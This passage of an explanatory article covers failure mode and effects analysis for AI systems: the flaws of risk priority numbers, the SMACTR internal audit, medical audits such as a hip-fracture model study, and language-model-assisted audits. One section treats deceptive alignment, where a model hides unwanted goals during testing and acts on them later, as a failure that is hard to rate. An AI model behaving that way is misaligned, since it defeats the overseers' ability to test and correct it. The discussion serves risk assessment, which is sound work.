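The label problem ranks first, although the night-time failure is the one that kills people. Raising the night-time occurrence rating from 4 to 5 would bring that row's score to 350 and reverse the order. Mercolli and colleagues say that the ratings are subjective because reliable data are often missing, so two competent teams could easily differ by one point.

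### Why the multiplication is unsound

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank categories without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team relabelled the top severity category 12 instead of 10, the categories would stay in the same order and the team would have learned nothing new about the detector, but the night-time row would score 12 × 4 × 7 = 336 and move into first place.

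Even when the anchors are real frequencies, the scores distort them. On the medical scale, the boundary for the top occurrence score is 500 times the boundary for the bottom one (5% against 0.01%). For detection, the ratio is 2,000. A failure at both upper boundaries is a million times as likely to happen and go unnoticed as one at both lower boundaries, but its RPN is only 100 times as high if severity is the same. The products are also uneven, and the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different RPNs.

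Liu and colleagues reply that the RPN is for ranking risks and "is not a measure of safety". They advise against setting thresholds for acceptable risk, and see the number as a way to find what needs urgent attention and as a baseline for later audits. They see guiding critical thinking as the main benefit of an FMEA. One of the ML FMEA presenters similarly described the RPN as a way to compare defects.

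This is a good argument against treating an RPN below 100 as proof that a system is safe. It doesn't make the ranking reliable, though, because the relabelling changed the order of the two rows. As a safeguard, the ECSS draft treats any failure with catastrophic consequences as critical, whatever its score. Under that rule, a lower score can't reduce the night-time row's priority.

The car industry's 2019 handbook switched to a lookup table because of mathematical problems like these, according to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*. The table, called action priority, turns the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. Both pedestrian rows get a high priority. If better tests cut both detection scores to 4, both rows would have an RPN of 160, but the night-time row would stay high and the label row would drop to medium.

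The table avoids the bad arithmetic, but it still depends on the same subjective ratings. It also has only three priority levels, so a team with 50 high-priority rows needs another way to rank them.

### Rating a failure that nobody can count

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well during training and testing while hiding goals its developers wouldn't want, then acts on those goals later. An example from December 2025 rates its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence low but non-zero, and its detection extremely difficult.

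A team can argue for a severity rating from what the model could do with its abilities and access. To rate detection, researchers could train models to hide a goal and count how many the tests expose. A model that became deceptive without such training might be easier or harder to catch, but the count would give the team a starting point for discussing the rating.

Such an experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a deceptive model, and passing tests is weak evidence against deception when deception is so hard to detect. Suppose a team believes there is a 5% chance that its model is deceptive, and its tests would expose one deceptive model in ten. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. The 5% estimate is a judgement about what the training rewards, and the team should write down its reasons so that others can dispute them. The ECSS draft avoids this guess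 by assuming that the failure will happen, but that gives every imaginable catastrophe the same priority.

If "low but non-zero" becomes an occurrence rating of 2 on a ten-point scale, the RPN for deceptive alignment is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, which is lower than the RPN for the misread labels. The action priority table rates deceptive alignment high with an occurrence of 2 but low with an occurrence of 1, and no frequency data can settle which number is right.

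## Using the analysis in an algorithmic audit

In an internal algorithmic audit, a dedicated team of employees tests the worst of the ranked failure modes before launch and decides whether to release the system. The auditors check both the system and its development against the organisation's declared standards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) divides the audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR).

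Outside auditors usually start after a system is in use. They can often only send it inputs and look at the outputs, because companies tend to treat training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Employees can see both, and can recommend abandoning a project before it has harmed anyone. Raji and colleagues admit that the process is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but think high-stakes AI development needs to slow down anyway.

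### Failing a principle

Raji and colleagues centre the risk analysis on failures to meet the organisation's AI principles, such as fairness or privacy, instead of failures to perform a function. They compare such a failure to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. A photo booth that recognises 97% of smiles might pass every engineering test and still fail on fairness if most of the smiles it misses belong to autistic people.

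Using principles partly solves the problem with the function column, because a team that can't specify what counts as a smile can still say who ought to be able to use the booth. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that principles are vague, and suggest using them until more formal standards exist. The principle of fairness, for example, doesn't set a numerical threshold, so the auditors have to decide how large a gap between groups counts as a failure.

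### The FMEA through the five stages

Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI at production scale. They illustrate their framework with an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers have studied. Because both cases are hypothetical, they show how an audit should run but are not evidence that it works.

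In the scoping stage, the auditors review what the product is for and who it could affect, with little or no use of the system. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, drawing on outside experts and people from marginalised groups. The severity ratings start at this stage. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an excluded or dissatisfied customer, while a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

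The FMEA begins in the mapping stage. The auditors work out who is responsible for what, read the existing documents and interview the people building the system. The interviews can reveal choices that a performance figure doesn't show, such as whether the developers prefer false alarms or missed cases. For the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector could fail people with autism, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a different sort of photograph. The auditors rank these failures to decide what to test.

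During artifact collection, the auditors check that they have the documents they need. These include a model card, which describes how a model was built and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which similarly documents a data set. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them. The smile detector's training data come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. An auditor who reads that could add a row to the worksheet for missed smiles on older faces.

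Auditors then use the FMEA to prioritize their tests. They try to make the smile detector fail with inputs based on its failure modes. They run the screening tool on a range of user profiles, varying details that correlate with race or income, to see whether the model has learned a bias. They then update the FMEA with the results.

They also draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which combines likelihood and severity to grade each risk high, mid or low. Severity comes from the earlier stages, including the social impact assessment and the interviews. Likelihood comes from how often the failure occurred in adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. This is a poor guide to how often the failure will occur in use. If the smile detector fails on 30 out of 100 awkward photographs, its failure rate for ordinary customers could be much lower. The chart also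 has no equivalent of the detection rating. Raji and colleagues don't explain how to grade a failure that is rare but fatal, which is the most important case for the screening tool. An organisation would need to decide how to do so before it sees the results.

In the reflection stage, the auditors finalise the risk analysis and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. The developers of the smile detector might retrain it on more diverse data, leave the automatic trigger off by default and ask customers for permission before using it. The consultancy could then approve the smile detector, but it might delay or cancel the screening tool. Both decisions are sensible, but the FMEA may not have contributed much to the decision about the screening tool, because the danger to children was already clear during scoping.

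### The medical version

Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for medicine in 2022. A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it but can control which patients it is used for and who checks its output. The medical audit therefore gives developers and users different tasks.

| Stage | Developers | Users, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Look for known risks in published and unpublished evidence and in the training data | Look for known risks in published evidence and in the clinical task |
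| Artifact collection | Describe the training and test data | Describe the data the model receives in use |
| Testing | Analyse errors, test subgroups, run adversarial tests | The same, with adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Retrain the model, change its threshold, or change the workflow or intended use | Add human oversight, limit the model's use or withdraw it |

The FMEA covers the AI system and the clinical task around it. Auditors map the system by tracing how it selects and processes its inputs and by looking for faults in similar products. They also need someone who knows what happens before the model receives a scan and after it produces a result to help map the task. For example, a positive result from a hip-fracture detector might lead to a patient being admitted under an orthopaedic team, so the consequences of a false alarm depend partly on what that team does next.

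Auditors can also use the RPN to choose which subgroups to test. Hospital data usually include a patient's age and sex, but many other features that could affect a model have no label. Someone has to go through the images to add them, which can take a lot of time. Liu and colleagues suggest using the FMEA's priorities to decide which labels are worth the effort.

One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. Its overall AUC (area under the curve) was 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for x-rays showing a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, but only 0.77 for x-rays without one. The model had partly learned to detect the treatment, and it did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

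### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the medical version to a real model in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The model detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone, and its developers had trained it on 45,786 hip x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The researchers compared the model with radiologists, tested it on data from another country and carried out the audit, which included an FMEA.

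The model and five radiologists read 400 x-rays from the same hospital's emergency patients, half of them with fractures. None of these patients were in the training data. The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. Part of this gap came from the scoring. The radiologists could say that a fracture was likely but needed more imaging. In the main analysis, the researchers didn't count this as finding the fracture, because they wanted to know whether the model could avoid the extra imaging. When they treated "likely" answers as definite ones, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

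The second test used 81 x-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in the United States, 40 of them with fractures. In the table, sensitivity is the share of fractures the model found, and specificity is the share of fracture-free x-rays that it cleared. The cut-off, also called the operating point, is the score above which the model reports a fracture.

| Test | X-rays | Cut-off | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
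|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, comparison with radiologists | 400 | 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Adelaide, usual proportion of fractures | 4,577 | 0.62 | 0.994 | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| Stanford, original cut-off | 81 | 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, new cut-off | 81 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At Stanford the AUC hardly changed, but the model missed a quarter of the fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say this would make it clinically unusable there. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the x-rays, so it can stay high when the cut-off is in the wrong place. A much lower cut-off restored the sensitivity, but the researchers chose it using the same 81 x-rays, so a hospital would need to check it on new ones. In Oakden-Rayner (2021), *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a thesis that includes an earlier version of the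 study, the team says it has no reasonable explanation for the shift.

For the audit, a radiologist defined subgroups in advance by the location and type of fracture. The team tested the model on these subgroups, and on subgroups by age and sex, and found nothing obviously wrong. The radiologist then looked at each of the model's ten errors on the 400 x-rays: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Patients with abnormal bones or joints seemed to come up too often. The team went back through all 400 x-rays and found six such patients, who had either a severely deformed hip or Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. The model's error rate was 50% on these cases, compared with 2.5% overall.

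That 50% is three errors in six cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 12% to 88%, and the team only defined the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that the audit was meant to find possible problems, not to prove them statistically. This is reasonable as long as someone follows up with more cases. The proposed response was to monitor the problem and, if more cases confirmed it, perhaps exclude patients with deformities from the model's intended use. Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care.

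The model also missed a fracture that a person would easily see, because the bone had moved far out of place. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model suggested that it relied on a curve along the inside of the hip, and the broken pieces in this x-ray happened to form a similar curve. The researchers say that little can be concluded from one case.

The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) quotes Oakden-Rayner as saying that the risks "were only detected via audit". How much the FMEA contributed is less certain. It's unclear from the article whether the worksheet, which is in its appendix, listed abnormal bones before the radiologist inspected the errors. Even if it did, the team hadn't chosen abnormal bones in advance as a subgroup to test. The team found the problem by looking at the errors, which it could have done without an FMEA.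 The worksheet might still have helped the team decide what to do about it.

The team also had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so it couldn't test whether the model worked equally well for different racial and ethnic groups. Ranking the failure modes could not make up for the missing data.

### More recent work

Using an FMEA to choose tests differs from how researchers usually audit foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. According to a brief survey in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), these audits mainly measure capabilities with standard benchmarks. Most research on particular components examines them in isolation. An auditor who starts from the available benchmarks may never test for a serious failure that has no benchmark.

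*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes a recent FMEA of the RPA, a clinical AI tool for planning radiotherapy. The team included three medical physicists, three software developers and quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the tool. Earlier studies had listed some of the tool's failure modes. Each member separately asked a language model of their choice to suggest more, and one member gave the model the user manual and workflow guides.

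The participants chose not to standardise their prompts or settings because they wanted as many ideas as possible. This makes the exercise hard to reproduce, but that matters less for a list of suggestions than for ratings, because a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, while a bad rating can cause a serious failure to be ranked too low. The exercise was also narrower than a SMACTR audit because it aimed to find missing failure modes, not to check the tool against a set of principles.

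*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to automate audits of medical image models. The agent asks about the hospital's imaging devices, image compression, lighting and patients. It then chooses performance measures and simulates changes the model might encounter there, such as slightly rotated images. Its report explains the failure modes it found and suggests fixes. A team could use the results to update the occurrence ratings in its FMEA. The audit isn't itself an FMEA, because its failure modes come from the tests instead of determining which tests to run.

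### Who audits, and how much risk is acceptable

Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit and share its interests. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They recommend following a fixed procedure and keeping records that would let someone else reconstruct the main decisions. Those records could also support an external audit, but only if the organisation lets outsiders see them.

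Oakden-Rayner helped develop the hip-fracture model and later defined the fracture subgroups and reviewed the model's errors for the audit. The audit still reported serious weaknesses, so a personal stake doesn't necessarily prevent an auditor from finding fault. But an auditor with no stake might have found more.

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out medical audits, though they would like developers and health providers to do them together. The work requires both clinical and computing skills, which standard medical training doesn't combine. A hospital's auditors are independent of the developer, but they may be reluctant to criticise a product their employer has just bought.

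Auditors also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close the error rates for different groups have to be, and they have no general answer. Safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk, and Raji and colleagues suggest that similar standards could be developed for ethics. The RPN only ranks risks, so it can't be used to set the limit. Liu and colleagues say the decision depends on the clinical setting. One of their options is a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance agreed in advance, below which the hospital immediately stops using the model.

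*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that each hospital set its own go/no-go thresholds before it audits a clinical language model. The audit compares the model's errors with clinicians' errors on the same cases. In a made-up example with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. That is about twice the 0.7% of cases in which both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

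These figures could also inform an FMEA's detection rating, though the proposal itself is not an FMEA. The model is wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the clinician is also wrong in a fifth of those. That fifth is at the boundary for the worst detection score on the medical scale. The clinicians worked without seeing the model's answer. The share could be higher in practice, because some clinicians might accept a wrong answer they would not have reached themselves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends repeating the audit with clinicians using the model.

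Small numbers are a problem here too. Fifteen shared errors in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 2.5%. A hospital with a limit of 2% couldn't tell whether the model had passed. Under the proposal, the hospital would have to check more cases or restrict how it uses the model.
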